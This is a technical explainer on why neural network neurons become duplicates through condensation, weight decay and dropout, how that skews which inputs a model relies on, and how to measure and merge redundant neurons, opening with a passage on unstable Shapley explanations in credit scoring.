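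In a credit simulation by Caraker and colleagues with 25 models and five correlated kinds of income, the main reason for refusal depended on the model for 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants. The researchers propose giving applicants the averaged explanation because it is more stable. However, only one model would make the decision in practice, and the averaged explanation could include an input that played no part in it. The instability is a good reason to add a warning, or to report the combined contribution of the income inputs in the deployed model.

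A lender who wants a stable explanation can deploy all 25 models and use the mean of their outputs as the score. Averaging the individual models' Shapley values then gives the exact Shapley values for that score, because the Shapley values of a sum of models equal the sum of the models' Shapley values. This requires averaging the signed values for each applicant. DASH averages absolute values, which can give a different result. If an input contributes 1 in one model and −1 in another, its average absolute attribution is 1, but its attribution for the average of the two outputs is 0.

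Caraker and colleagues suggest wording for a disclosure, which tells readers to treat unstable inputs as "interchangeable contributors". That is too strong, since two inputs can swap places across retrained models while the deployed model uses only one of them. For the credit example, a disclosure in plain words could read:

> We trained this model 25 times on the same data, changing only the random seed. All 25 versions were about equally accurate. Income and debt together had the largest effect on the score in every version, but income came first in 17 versions and debt in 8. We therefore report them as tied. Recalculating the results for a single version did not change their order, so the variation comes from retraining. Income has the larger effect in the version we use now, but this could change when we next update the model. These results describe how the model calculates its score,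 not what causes people to miss payments.

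## Why neurons learn duplicate representations

How closely a network's output follows an input depends partly on how many hidden neurons carry that input's signal, even though attribution methods describe the output only as a function of the inputs. Neurons duplicate each other because training turns many of their weight vectors toward the same few directions. Two common training techniques, weight decay and dropout, strengthen this tendency.

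### Neurons that start equal stay equal

Suppose two ReLU neurons in a layer have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight c. For each training example, the gradient for a neuron's outgoing weight is the output error times the neuron's activation. The gradient for its incoming weights is the output error times c times the inputs if the neuron is active, and zero if it is inactive. These quantities are the same for both neurons, so every training step changes both neurons equally and they stay identical. A layer of 1,000 neurons that all start equal can therefore never do more than a single neuron. If every weight and bias starts at zero, the activations and outgoing weights are zero, so the weight gradients are zero and only the output bias can change.

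Training software sets the starting weights at random so that neurons don't start out identical. Shuffling the training examples would not separate two identical neurons, because both receive the same examples. Dropout can separate them, because it may switch off one and leave the other on.

Two neurons with the same incoming weights but outgoing weights of 0.9 and 0.1 usually move apart, because the gradient for the first neuron's incoming weights is nine times as large. They stay together only where this gradient is zero. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) describes a general result of this kind, the *embedding principle*. If all of a narrow network's gradients are zero, they stay zero when you split one neuron into two with the same incoming weights and divide its outgoing weight between them in any proportion. Every wide network therefore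 has points with duplicate neurons where training could stop, although some are unstable because the wider network has new ways to lower the loss.

### Why random starting weights do not prevent duplicates

Neurons start with different random weights, but training updates them all by the same rule. If that rule has only a few stable end points and the layer has many more neurons, many of them will end up at the same ones. In *condensation*, many neurons in a layer align to a few shared directions. A neuron's direction is the vector of its incoming weights and bias, scaled to length one. Two ReLU neurons with the same direction have proportional activations, so they are duplicates.

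Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, first described how this happens in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and very small starting weights:

1. The outputs are almost zero at first, so the error on each example is set almost entirely by its label. The neurons hardly affect each other's training.
2. Each neuron turns. If its outgoing weight is positive, it turns towards the sum of the examples that currently activate it, each multiplied by its label. With labels of 1 and −1, positive examples attract the neuron and negative ones repel it. If its outgoing weight is negative, the effects are reversed. As the neuron turns, it may become active on some examples and inactive on others, which changes the sum.
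3. Once the neuron points along this sum, its direction settles. The data allow only a limited number of such directions.
4. The neurons keep growing along these directions until they are large enough to affect the output. Only then does the loss fall substantially.

Neurons take about the same time to turn however small their starting weights are, because the speed of turning depends on the data and not on the weights' size. The same is true of the weights' percentage growth, so smaller weights take longer to grow to a useful size, which gives the neurons more time to turn.

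The simplest case is a single training example with inputs (1, 0) and a label of 1. Two neurons without biases start with incoming weight vectors 60° to either side of (1, 0), so the vectors are 120° apart. Each neuron has a positive outgoing weight equal to the length of its incoming weight vector. The second input is always zero, so training never changes the neurons' weights on it. Their weights on the first input grow until the output reaches 1.

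| Starting length of each neuron's incoming weights | Angle between the neurons after training |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.14° |
| 0.1 | 14° |
| 0.5 | 68° |

With larger starting weights, the neurons fit the example before they have turned very far. In very wide networks the effect can disappear, because many tiny changes together can fit the data without any single neuron having to turn. Researchers call this *lazy training*. Suppose all weights in a two-layer network with m neurons start with a standard deviation of m^(−g). According to the theory that Xu, Zhang and Zhou summarise, as m grows, training becomes lazy if g is below 1/2 and condenses the neurons if g is above 1/2. With 10,000 neurons, a standard deviation of 0.1 (g = 0.25) would be on the lazy side and 0.001 (g = 0.75) on the condensing side. In networks of finite width, the change is gradual.

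The number of groups can increase during training. Xu, Zhang and Zhou trained 100 neurons with tiny starting weights to fit a curve made of four ReLU pieces. The neurons first gathered in a few directions and later spread to more. This may happen because the first groups remove most of the error, and the remaining errors then pull neurons in other directions.

Larger networks also condense, but unevenly. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the filters in the last convolutional layer formed clear groups, while those in the first layer grouped much less. Xu, Zhang and Zhou describe condensation as a tendency that training settings can strengthen or suppress, and caution against expecting extreme condensation in every network.

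### What the proofs assume

Maennel and colleagues' account applies to infinitely small starting weights. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024) proved a version for weights of finite size in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*. Their theorem covers two-class classification in which any two examples are less than 90° apart if they share a label and more than 90° apart otherwise. It also assumes infinitely small training steps and that each neuron's outgoing weight is equal in size to the length of its incoming weight vector.

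Under these conditions, each neuron with a positive outgoing weight ends the early phase either active on every positive example and no negative one, or inactive on all the data, in which case it learns nothing more. The same holds for neurons with negative outgoing weights, with the classes reversed. By the end of training, the layer's incoming weights have a *stable rank* of at most 2. Stable rank measures how many directions the weights effectively use, so the layer works much like a layer of two neurons, however many it has.

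The theorem applies only when the starting weights are extremely small. Ignoring the theorem's unspecified constants, 100 examples with cosines of at least 0.25 within a class and at most −0.25 between classes would require starting weights below 10^(−400), which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to store. Min and colleagues saw the predicted behaviour on handwritten digits with far larger starting weights, so the theorem's size limit probably reflects the method of proof more than the point at which alignment stops.

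In *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) extended the result to much more general data and to regression. Their limit on the starting weights depends on the data but not on the number of neurons. They note that researchers have worked out the whole course of training mostly for datasets with only one or two stable directions.

They also found that alignment can do harm. In a simple dataset they constructed, the early phase leaves no neuron pointing in a direction the network needs later. Training then stops without fitting the data, even with infinitely many neurons, because the extra neurons have turned the same way as the rest.

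### When training examples point the same way

Neurons form a single group when all the training examples pull them in similar directions. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (Chistikov, Englert and Lazić, 2023) studies a network trained to reproduce the outputs of one "teacher" neuron. The "correlated inputs" in its subtitle are training examples, not columns. Every example lies within 45° of the teacher's direction, so any two examples are less than 90° apart.

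They proved that, if the starting weights are small enough, all neurons that begin active on some example and have positive outgoing weights turn towards the same direction, which is the sum of the examples, each weighted by its label. Those with negative outgoing weights turn away from every example until they become inactive. The aligned neurons then grow and turn together until they reproduce the teacher. The hardest part of the proof is showing that they stay aligned as they do so.

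The neurons become exact copies only in the limit as the starting weights shrink to zero. For any fixed starting size, small angles between them generally remain even after unlimited training. In networks of 200 neurons with between 4 and 1,024 inputs, Chistikov and colleagues found that the largest angle between active neurons fell as the starting weights became smaller. This happened even though the weights were much larger than the proof allows and many examples lay slightly more than 45° from the teacher.

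Correlated columns affect the direction the neurons share. Suppose x1 and x2 are exact copies, x3 is independent of them, and the label equals x1. All three inputs have variance one, and their joint distribution is symmetric around zero. For any neuron with a positive outgoing weight, the average pull over all the data is (0.5, 0.5, 0), counting examples where the neuron is inactive as zero. Such neurons turn towards equal weights on x1 and x2 and no weight on x3, and neurons with negative outgoing weights turn the opposite way. The layer ends up with two groups of duplicates, all of which weight x1 and x2 equally.

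When every neuron receives both copies of an input, duplicate neurons don't favour one copy over the other. Duplicates matter more when different neurons carry different signals.

### Weight decay after the data are fitted

Large starting weights don't rule out duplicates if training uses weight decay. When several neurons are active on the same examples and have positive outgoing weights, we can draw each neuron's effect on the output as an arrow, equal to its incoming weight vector multiplied by its outgoing weight. On those examples, the output depends only on the sum of the arrows. The smallest weight-decay penalty that can produce these arrows is proportional to the sum of their lengths.

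Two arrows of length 1 that are 60° apart have a total length of 2, but their sum is 1.73 long. Two parallel arrows could produce the same output with a total length of 1.73, which lowers the penalty by 13%. The penalty is the same however the two neurons divide this length. Weight decay therefore favors aligning the neurons but not merging them into one.

The argument fails for neurons that are active on different examples. Chistikov and colleagues proved that, for some datasets, a network whose neurons point in different directions can fit the data with smaller weights than any network whose neurons all point in the same direction.

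In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied how neurons become duplicates during training. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU neurons, starting from large weights, to fit four points on a curve, and found that the duplication happened in three stages.

In the first stage, the network fitted the data quickly, reaching its lowest training loss at epoch 447 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The neurons' directions were still widely scattered.

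In the second stage, weight decay shrank the neurons until their sizes levelled off around epoch 16,000. Weight decay always holds the outputs slightly short of the labels, and the remaining error keeps turning the neurons. In a simplified version with one example, the shortfall is λ/(K + λ) of the label, where λ is the strength of the weight decay and K measures how strongly the output responds to changes in the weights. The shortfall is 1% when K is 99 times λ, and it rises to 10% as the weights shrink and K falls to 9 times λ. The pull on the neurons' directions grows with the shortfall.

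In the third stage, the neurons' sizes hardly changed but their directions converged. The spread within each group shrank roughly exponentially, and by epoch 80,000 the groups were tight. The error on new points also fell long after the network had fitted the training points. The network already fitted the four training points closely at epoch 447, when it had few duplicate neurons, and still did at epoch 80,000, when most of its neurons were duplicates.

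The theory explains why the neurons converge but doesn't predict the whole course of training. The first-stage result holds in the limit of very wide networks. The third-stage result assumes that each neuron stays active on the same examples and that the directions attracting the neurons drift slowly. Xu, Lin and colleagues base the assumption of slow drift on their observation that the neurons' sizes level off. The theory also doesn't imply that the shared directions match those in the true function, and further experiments produced more shared directions than were needed to represent that function.

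They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on a small artificial task. With weight decay, many rows of two weight matrices in its first layer became aligned, and the model did much better on combinations of instructions that were absent from training.

### Dropout and the value of spare copies

Dropout on hidden neurons is a more direct reason for duplication. A signal held in several neurons survives when dropout switches one of them off during training.

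Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, calculated the size of this effect for dropout on the last hidden layer. They define a neuron's contribution to the output as its activation times its outgoing weight. If dropout switches off half of the neurons at random and doubles the rest, the expected squared error on an example rises by the sum of the squared contributions. If one neuron supplies an output of 1, the increase is 1. If two neurons supply 0.5 each, it is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and if ten supply 0.1 each, it is 0.1.

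Specialisation doesn't give this protection. Suppose two examples both have a label of 1, and a different neuron handles each. Each example then depends on a single neuron, so the increase is 1 for each. If the two neurons share both examples equally, the increase is halved. Weight decay doesn't favour any particular number of aligned copies, but dropout always favours more.

Neurons can make equal contributions on the training data without having equal weights. With only one training example, neurons pointing in many different directions can make the same contribution, and Zhang and Xu note that dropout then produces no condensation. With more examples, fewer such differences are possible. For networks with a single input, they proved that if two ReLU neurons face the same way and switch on at different points between the same two neighbouring examples, a tiny change in the weights can lower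 the dropout penalty without changing the fit. The result does not cover the end intervals of the data, and the proof uses a network with a separate linear term.

One experiment used networks of 1,000 neurons whose starting weights were too large for ordinary training to condense them. Dropout made the neurons gather in a few directions. The noise from training on only two examples at a time did not, so not every kind of randomness produces duplicates. In another experiment, a network was first trained without dropout until it fitted the data. Switching dropout on and adding the calculated penalty directly each then condensed the neurons, which is good evidence that the penalty is responsible.

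The effect also appeared in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Zhang and Xu counted how many directions they needed for every neuron to lie close to at least one, and they needed fewer with dropout. This agrees with Proca and colleagues' finding that dropout increases redundancy in the hidden layers of small networks.

### Twenty-six neurons for colour, four for shape

Duplicate neurons affect explanations when a layer holds more copies of one signal than of another. In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) propose that networks copy simple signals into many neurons and complex signals into few, which they call the *feature replication hypothesis*.

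The researchers trained a four-layer image network to tell handwritten 1s from 5s. In the training images, the 1s were on reddish backgrounds and the 5s on greenish ones. Colour predicted the digit well but not perfectly, because the two colour ranges overlapped slightly, while shape predicted it perfectly. The last hidden layer had 32 neurons. The researchers counted a neuron as a colour neuron if its activation correlated above 0.9 with colour, and as a shape neuron if it correlated above 0.9 with shape.

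One network had 26 colour neurons and 4 shape neurons, even though shape predicted the correct answer better. It was right on 99.9% of new images with the usual colours but only 59.1% when the colours were random (guessing would give 50%), so it largely failed to use the shape information it had encoded.

The count comes from a single small network and an easy task, so it illustrates the hypothesis without showing how common such imbalances are. It fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that training spreads simple properties over more neurons. Condensation might explain why. If the simple signal dominates the early errors, most neurons will turn towards it first, leaving only a few to turn towards the other signal. Addepalli and colleagues did not test whether this happened in their network.

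### Why the output layer favours the copied signal

The output layer of a classifier combines the hidden neurons' activations linearly. If this layer can separate the classes perfectly, prolonged training without weight decay moves its weights towards the *maximum-margin* solution. This is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every example an output of at least 1 on the correct side.

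Addepalli and colleagues work this out for two equally good signals. The label y is 1 or −1, and each signal equals y plus its own independent noise, spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. One neuron carries the second signal, and d neurons carry copies of the first. The solution takes three steps:

1. The hardest positive example is the one where both signals are as low as possible, at 0.5. If W is the total weight on the copies and v is the weight on the single neuron, this example requires 0.5·W + 0.5·v ≥ 1, so W + v must be at least 2.
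2. The layer has d + 1 weights that must add up to 2. Their sum of squares is smallest when they are all equal, at 2/(d + 1) each.
3. The copied signal therefore gets a total weight of 2d/(d + 1), and the other signal gets 2/(d + 1).

| Copies of the first signal | Total weight on the first signal | Weight on the second signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 26 | 1.93 | 0.07 |

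If all the activations had the same scale, the totals would be 1.73 for the signal with 26 neurons and 0.27 for the signal with 4.

The copied signal contributes a larger share of the output because spreading a weight over several neurons reduces its sum of squares. A total weight of W has a sum of squares of W² on one neuron, but W²/5 when split equally over five. Five copies have the same effect as one input √5 times as large, so the earlier formula for inputs of different scale produces the same split, with 5/6 of the output coming from the copied signal.

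The imbalance does no harm as long as both signals agree with the label. Now suppose the first signal consists only of its noise, while the second works as before. With equal weights, the classifier still makes no errors, because noise of at most 0.5 can't outweigh a signal of at least 0.5. With weights of 1.67 and 0.33, it gets 30% of cases wrong. Both classifiers receive the same two signals and differ only in how many neurons carried the first one during training.

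### A penalty that counts each signal once

Addepalli and colleagues' remedy is to require that the network's output contain enough information to reconstruct the hidden layer. They train a second, usually linear, function that takes the output and tries to recover the activation of every neuron in the last hidden layer. The training loss then includes a penalty on the reconstruction error:

penalty = ‖h − T(W·h)‖

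Here, h is the list of activations, W·h is the network's output before its conversion to probabilities, and T is the reconstruction. In the theoretical example, the error is measured on the worst-reconstructed neuron. Five copies of a signal therefore count no more than one, because recovering the signal recovers every copy. If the output mainly follows the copied signal, the neuron with the other signal is hard to recover. With weights of 1.67 for the copied signal and 0.33 for the other, the best linear reconstruction of that neuron has a mean squared error of 0.11. When the two signals have equal total weights, every neuron has an error of 0.04, the lowest possible error for the worst-reconstructed neuron. The penalty therefore restores the equal split that the output layer would have learned without copies.

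For the coloured digits, the researchers retrained only the output layer with this penalty. They froze the hidden layers, so the 26 colour neurons and 4 shape neurons did not change.

| | Ordinary training | Output layer retrained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the usual colours | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy with random colours | 59.1% | 64.9% |
| Average correlation of output with colour neurons | 0.81 | 0.71 |
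| Average correlation of output with shape neurons | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The output moved towards shape, as the theory predicts, but colour still dominated. A classifier that used only shape could be right almost every time, so a rise of 5.8 percentage points closes only a small part of the gap.

The researchers then applied the penalty to a ten-class version of the images that Shah and colleagues used, which pair a digit with a photograph. One ResNet-18 processed the digit and another the photograph, and a shared output layer combined their activations. When the researchers replaced the digit activations with their average to measure how well the network could use the photograph alone, accuracy was 51.9%. Accuracy rose to 65.1% when they trained a new output layer on images with randomly shuffled digits, and a network trained from the start on such images reached 88.5%. The original network had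 therefore learned less from the photographs than it could have, and its output layer used only part of what it had learned.

Retraining the output layer with the penalty raised the accuracy to 59.1%, which recovered about half of what the output layer had left unused. Freezing the new output layer and training the hidden layers with the same penalty then raised the accuracy to 68.1%. The order matters because a network that trains all its layers together can lower the penalty by making every hidden neuron a copy of the simple signal, which makes the layer easy to reconstruct. Training all the layers together in the second step gave 62.1%.

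The method also raised average accuracy from 63.3% to 66.8% on five standard image datasets that test a network on a new style or location. The researchers chose the settings without using data from the test condition.

### What the number of copies can decide

Two networks can encode the same signals equally well and still rely on different inputs, because one has more copies of a signal than the other. A network's predictions can therefore follow colour even when it has also learned another signal that is at least as reliable, as happened with the coloured digits.

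The size of a neuron's activations and the way the output layer is trained matter as well as the number of copies. One neuron whose activations are five times as large as the others' has as much influence on a maximum-margin output layer as 25 copies. An L1 penalty on the output layer's weights would remove the advantage of copies, because the penalty on a total weight of W is the same whether it is on one neuron or split across five.

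The image experiments do not separate these explanations, because Addepalli and colleagues did not vary the number of copies while keeping everything else fixed. An analyst could vary it by freezing the hidden layers, keeping one neuron from each group of duplicates at its original scale, and retraining the output layer. If the new predictions depend more on shape, the extra colour neurons were part of the reason the original predictions depended on colour.

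## How to measure and merge duplicate neurons

An analyst must decide which neurons are duplicates before counting how many carry each signal. Researchers compare neurons' incoming weights, correlate their activations, predict each neuron from the others, or delete most of a layer and test what remains. Comparing incoming weights detects only the narrowest kind of redundancy and deletion detects the broadest, so a layer can look highly redundant by one measure and not at all by another.

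### Similar incoming weights

The *cosine similarity* of two neurons is the cosine of the angle between their incoming weight vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and computing it takes no data. RoyChowdhury, Sharma and Learned-Miller, in *Reducing Duplicate Filters in Deep Neural Networks*, used it on the first layer of small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. They linked every pair of neurons with a cosine above 0.9 and counted each connected set as one group:

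| Neurons in the layer | Groups, trained without dropout | Groups, trained with 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 95 |
| 500 | 277 | 290 |
| 1,000 | 356 | 368 |

Keeping one neuron per group would remove 9% of the neurons in the narrowest layer and 64% in the widest. Convolutional networks had few near-duplicates in their first layer and none in later layers.

Dropout slightly reduced the number of duplicates here, but Zhang and Xu found that it made neurons gather in fewer directions. The two results may be compatible, because dropout favours equal contributions, which don't require similar weights.

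Ayinde, Inanc and Zurada (2019), in *On Correlation of Features Extracted by Deep Neural Networks*, merged groups by their average similarity instead, which avoids long chains of loosely related neurons. In networks trained on handwritten digits, the number of redundant neurons grew almost linearly with layer width. Networks with sigmoid activations, which map every value to between 0 and 1, had more redundant neurons than ReLU networks. Some of these comparisons used a cosine threshold of only 0.5, which counts neurons up to 60° apart as similar.

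Cosine similarity can be wrong in both directions, because it ignores how the inputs vary together. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the correlation between two neurons' weighted sums is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

The correlation between two neurons' pre-activations equals the cosine of their weight vectors only when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If x1 and x2 are exact copies, a neuron that reads only x1 and one that reads only x2 with the same weight and bias have identical activations but a cosine of 0. The cosine also leaves out the bias. Two ReLU neurons that read the same standard normal input with a weight of 1, but have biases of 0 and −2, have a cosine of 1. Their activations have a correlation of only 0.44, because the second neuron outputs zero on 98% of examples.

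### Correlated activations

Correlating activations over a sample of data avoids both problems. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) used a set of yes-or-no questions to correlate neurons in the first, middle and last blocks of two language models. They counted 907,352 pairs with an absolute correlation of at least 0.8 in Phi-2, but only 21,644 in Llama-2-7B.

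These counts are less significant than they look. A block of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 of these neurons, so the three blocks contain about 182 million pairs, and 21,644 is about one pair in 8,400. Counting pairs also exaggerates large groups. A single group of about 1,350 mutually correlated neurons would account for every pair counted in Phi-2. Some of Phi-2's pairs may also matter little to the output, because correlation ignores scale and 21.5% of the neurons in its first block stayed close to zero on every example.

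The counts are also sensitive to small changes in the network. Singh and Sajjad repeated the counts after *quantization*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. The 8-bit version of Phi-2 had 17% fewer highly correlated pairs than the original, while the 8-bit version of Llama-2-7B had 11% more. An analyst should therefore check how much a count changes with the threshold and the data before comparing two networks.

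Another approach compares what neurons appear to represent. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) assigns each neuron a vector that describes its meaning, measures how similar each neuron is to its closest match, and averages these similarities over the set. According to the paper, neurons can be similar in meaning without being interchangeable. Zebra stripes and boarfish stripes are similar concepts, but a network that has to tell the two animals apart may need a separate neuron for each.

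### Redundancy without matching pairs

Pairwise correlation misses a neuron that equals the sum of two others. As with inputs, regressing each neuron on all the others detects such a neuron, provided there are many more examples than neurons.

The regression can also reveal redundancy that no pair of neurons shows. Suppose a layer receives two independent signals, a and b, each with variance one, and its four neurons always stay active, so that they act linearly. Apart from a constant, their activations are:

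- n1 = a
- n2 = (a + b)/√2
- n3 = b
- n4 = (a − b)/√2

No two of these four neurons have an absolute correlation above 0.71, so a search for duplicates at a threshold of 0.8 finds none. But any two of them determine both signals, and therefore the other two neurons exactly, so any two can be removed without losing information.

| Neurons compared | Cosine of incoming weights | Correlation of activations | R² from the other neurons |
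|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights and bias, up to scale | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One reads x1 and the other reads its copy, x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Same weights, biases of 0 and −2 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| The four neurons n1 to n4 | At most 0.71 | At most 0.71 | 1 |

The broadest test keeps a random subset of the layer and measures accuracy. The result depends on whether you retrain the output layer. Suppose the label is the sign of a, both signals are normally distributed, and the output is 0.5·n1 + 0.354·n2 + 0.354·n4, which equals a. If only n2 and n3 remain and the weights stay the same, the output becomes 0.25·a + 0.25·b and is right 75% of the time. A retrained output layer could compute a exactly as √2·n2 − n3 and always be right. Retraining tests only whether the subset still contains the necessary information. Testing without retraining is stricter because the existing output weights must also work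 with that subset.

### Clones in wide networks

Doimo and colleagues used the stricter test on three tasks. They kept a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer, set the layer's other activations to zero and measured the test error without retraining. They drew 500 random subsets of each size.

The researchers measured the gap between a subset's error and the error of 20 of the widest networks averaged together. Above a critical subset size, this gap shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of neurons kept, so keeping four times as many neurons halved it. For example, a gap of 2 percentage points with 100 neurons would become 1 point with 400. Random subsets above the critical size also did about as well as complete networks trained with a last layer of the same size. Below the critical size, the error fell faster as neurons were added.

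| Task | Neurons in the last hidden layer | Critical subset size | Subsets of that size in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even handwritten digit | 512 | about 50 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 | about 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | about 200 | about 5 |

Doimo and colleagues call a subset above the critical size a *clone* for three further reasons. The subset still classifies almost every training example correctly. A linear regression from its activations reconstructs the whole layer with an R² close to 1. The errors of that reconstruction are almost uncorrelated between neurons, as they would be if each neuron added its own independent noise to shared signals. The inverse square root is consistent with this, because independent noise averages out at that rate.

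A clone is a group of neurons, and its neurons need not match those of another clone one to one. If the 512 neurons for CIFAR-10 carried about 100 different signals, with five copies of each, a random subset of 100 neurons would miss about a third of the signals. That is hard to reconcile with an R² near 1. The results fit a layer that mixes its signals across all neurons, like n1 to n4, or one that holds many copies of a few signals. The second is realistic, since Doimo and colleagues estimated that about 12 coordinates are enough to describe the layer's activations. Only comparing individual neurons could distinguish the two.

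Clones appeared only in networks trained with weight decay and to zero training error. Without weight decay, the error did not follow the inverse square root and the reconstruction errors stayed correlated. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet still misclassified about 8% of its training images, even with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer, and it had no clones. Widening only the last layer of a narrow network did not reduce its test error. But when the researchers widened the rest of a network and kept its last layer at 128 neurons, 16 of those neurons were enough to fit the training set.

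### What clones explain about generalisation

These results suggest why very wide networks can predict well on new data even though they have enough parameters to memorise the training set. Once the network has learned the signals it needs, extra neurons provide more noisy estimates of those signals instead of fitting chance patterns in the training data. The output layer averages these estimates, much like averaging the predictions of several networks.

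The timing of events during training gives some support for this account. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) reports that the CIFAR-10 network reached zero training error around epoch 160, while small random subsets of its neurons still made errors. Over the next 20 epochs, the subsets caught up, and the full network's test error fell from 4.8% to 3.9%. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 19.4% to 17.6% in the corresponding period. But the learning rate was also falling towards zero during these epochs, which often improves test accuracy by itself, so the clones may not have caused the improvement.

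Width can also help without clones. Widening most layers of the ImageNet network, including the last from 2,048 to 8,192 neurons, raised accuracy from 77.6% to 79.5% but produced no clones. The averaging argument also doesn't fully explain the rate of improvement, because it predicts how fast the noise in the output shrinks but not how many classification errors a given amount of noise causes. Doimo and colleagues note that earlier work on networks without weight decay found that the error fell as one over the width, not one over its square root.

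### Random subsets of pretrained layers

The ImageNet result seems to conflict with *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, which found high redundancy in ImageNet networks, including a ResNet50. The researchers took random subsets of neurons from the last hidden layer and trained a new linear classifier on each subset for a task other than ImageNet classification. With 20% of the neurons in the ResNet50's last hidden layer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of that with the whole layer.

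The researchers also measured what share of a layer they could discard at random while keeping 90% of its accuracy:

| Network (neurons in the layer) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (2,048) | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 (4,096) | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| ViT S-16 (384) | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |

The two papers tested different things. Doimo and colleagues kept the original output layer and the original 1,000-class task, while the other paper used new tasks with 10 to 102 classes and gave each subset its own classifier. A layer can be too narrow to duplicate everything it needs for 1,000 classes and still hold far more than it needs for ten. The 90% tolerance is also generous. If the whole layer is right 95% of the time, a subset can pass at 85.5%, with almost three times as many errors.

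A layer's redundancy also depends on its training and its width. A ResNet50 trained with *adversarial training*, which uses images altered to cause mistakes, was much more redundant than an ordinary one. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet also increased redundancy. When the researchers narrowed the last layer to eight neurons, they needed about 90% of those neurons to match the full layer.

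For the ordinary ResNet50, random subsets of more than about 20% of the layer's neurons did nearly as well as the same number of principal components. One would expect this if the layer mixes a limited number of signals across all its neurons.

### Merging exact copies

If two neurons in a layer have proportional activations, removing one of them is simple arithmetic. Suppose h2 = 2·h1, and the next layer gives h1 a weight of 0.4 and h2 a weight of 0.3. Their joint contribution is

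0.4·h1 + 0.3·(2·h1) = 1.0·h1

so we can delete h2 and set the weight on h1 to 1.0. If the layer feeds several neurons, the same calculation applies to each one's weights. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) also allows a constant offset between the neurons. If h2 = 2·h1 + 0.5, the extra contribution is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which we add to the next neuron's bias.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues merge groups of ReLU neurons in a similar way. They scale every neuron's incoming weights to length one, multiply its outgoing weights by the old length to compensate, and then sum the outgoing weights within each group. The merge is exact when the incoming weights and biases match after rescaling.

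Merging neurons because their *activations* match is riskier for anyone studying reliance. If two neurons read different copies of an input and have equal outgoing weights, the original network relies equally on both copies, but the merged network relies on only one. To find which inputs drive the original network, an analyst should calculate attributions before merging, or merge only neurons whose incoming weights and biases match.

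### What goes wrong with near-copies

Merging near-copies discards whatever distinguishes them. Suppose neurons h1 and h2 each have variance one and a correlation of 0.95, with outgoing weights of 0.4 and 0.3. The best linear prediction of h2 is 0.95·h1 plus a constant, so the merged weight is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.685. The error in predicting h2 has a standard deviation of 0.31, which causes a typical error of 0.3 × 0.31 = 0.09 in the output, about 14% of the output's standard deviation.

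The loss can be far worse when the outgoing weights have opposite signs. With a correlation of 0.99 and outgoing weights of 5 and −5, the output is five times the difference between the neurons and has a standard deviation of 0.71. Merging leaves a weight of 5 − 5 × 0.99 = 0.05, which removes almost all of the output. The loss is greater than in the previous example, despite the higher correlation, because the output depended on the small difference between the neurons.

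Averaging the biases, as RoyChowdhury and colleagues do within a group, causes a different kind of error. Suppose two ReLU neurons have the same incoming weight of 1, biases of 0 and −2, and outgoing weights of 1. Their sum starts to rise at x = 0 and becomes steeper at x = 2. The merged neuron, with a bias of −1 and an outgoing weight of 2, starts to rise at x = 1. The two functions agree below 0 and above 2, but at x = 1 the original gives 1 and the merged version gives 0.

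Sigmoid neurons need another method because doubling their incoming weights does not double their activations. Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026), in *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, replace a group with one new neuron fitted to the group's behaviour:

1. For each example, take a weighted average of the group's activations, giving more weight to neurons with larger outgoing weights.
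2. Convert this average back into the weighted sum that would have produced it. If two equally weighted neurons have activations of 0.8 and 0.6, the average is 0.7, which requires a sum of 0.85.
3. Find the incoming weights and bias that best predict these sums from the previous layer's activations, using linear regression.
4. Add up the group's outgoing weights and give the total to the new neuron.

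In networks trained on handwritten digits, Kuniya and Ohkubo found that weights were more useful for choosing which neurons to merge, while activations were more useful for constructing the replacement. They compared outgoing as well as incoming weights, which also tends to prevent merging pairs like the one with outgoing weights of 5 and −5.

### Merging compared with pruning

*Pruning* deletes neurons that seem unimportant without transferring their contribution to other neurons. RoyChowdhury and colleagues compared merging with a simple form of pruning that deletes the neurons with the smallest incoming weights. In fully connected networks, merging preserved more accuracy for the same number of neurons removed, at least for moderate reductions. In convolutional networks, pruning did as well or better, because there were few real duplicates and a looser threshold merged filters that did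 different things.

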